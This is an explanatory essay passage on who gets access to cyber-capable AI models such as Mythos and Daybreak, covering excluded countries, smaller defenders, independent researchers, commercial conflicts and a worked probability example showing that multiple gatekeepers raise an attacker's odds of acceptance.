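Anthropic's choice of partners affected far more than its customers. The June expansion of Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries. Hindustan Times names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries among them, along with bodies such as NATO and the payment network Swift. It names no country in Africa or Latin America.

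A country outside the programme still benefits from fixes to software that the whole world uses. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Nairobi can install the same update as one in New York. Exclusion matters more for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, because the programme's foreign partners have no reason to examine it. The excluded government has to rely on older models or hire an approved security firm, while its adversaries may be working on better tools of their own.

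A company could defend such a selection on grounds of urgency. There were only a few dozen places at first, so it made sense to begin with widely used software, and a public body would probably have taken longer to draw up a list. Governments might also have favoured their own agencies and companies, as the American government did in June when it restored Mythos first to organisations in the United States. That government also helps review the highest tier, so it continues to influence which foreign infrastructure can receive the same tests.

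Smaller defenders, such as a town's water company, may have nobody who knows how to use a hacking model. In response, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says the money will pay for subsidised access, training and technical help for essential services. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector security teams in the United States (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026). Both steps widen protection, but the companies chose who would benefit and could change their choices next year.

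Independent researchers can obtain Defense Access to Mythos but not the higher tiers, however skilled they are. This keeps some dangerous work inside organisations that Anthropic can hold responsible, but a lone expert who wants to study how well Mythos attacks a system may have to join a company first. Outsiders could then learn about the most dangerous abilities mainly from the developer and its approved partners, who may not want to publish bad news about a product they depend on.

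The developers also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Anthropic offers Mythos through its own product, Claude Security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* promotes one called Codex Security. A security firm that applies for access may be asking a competitor for permission to use the best tools in its trade. This is a problem even if both companies act fairly, because a rejected firm cannot easily tell whether it was turned down for safety or business reasons.

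When several developers offer similar hazardous models and each decides who may use its own, an honest applicant is less likely to be rejected by all of them, but an attacker is more likely to be accepted by at least one. Suppose each developer wrongly rejects an honest applicant 20% of the time and wrongly accepts an attacker 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. With one developer, the honest applicant has a 20% chance of getting no model. With three, that chance falls to 0.2³, or less than 1%, but the attacker's chance of getting at least one model rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

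Developers could reduce the second problem by warning one another about attackers they have caught, but if they also shared their lists of rejected applicants, an honest researcher wrongly rejected by one company would be rejected by the others too. A right of appeal to an independent body would deal with wrongful refusals more directly, without giving attackers more places to apply. The body would need access to confidential evidence and staff who understood the work. It would also have to decide within days, because a defender who wins access after a year has missed most of the head start.
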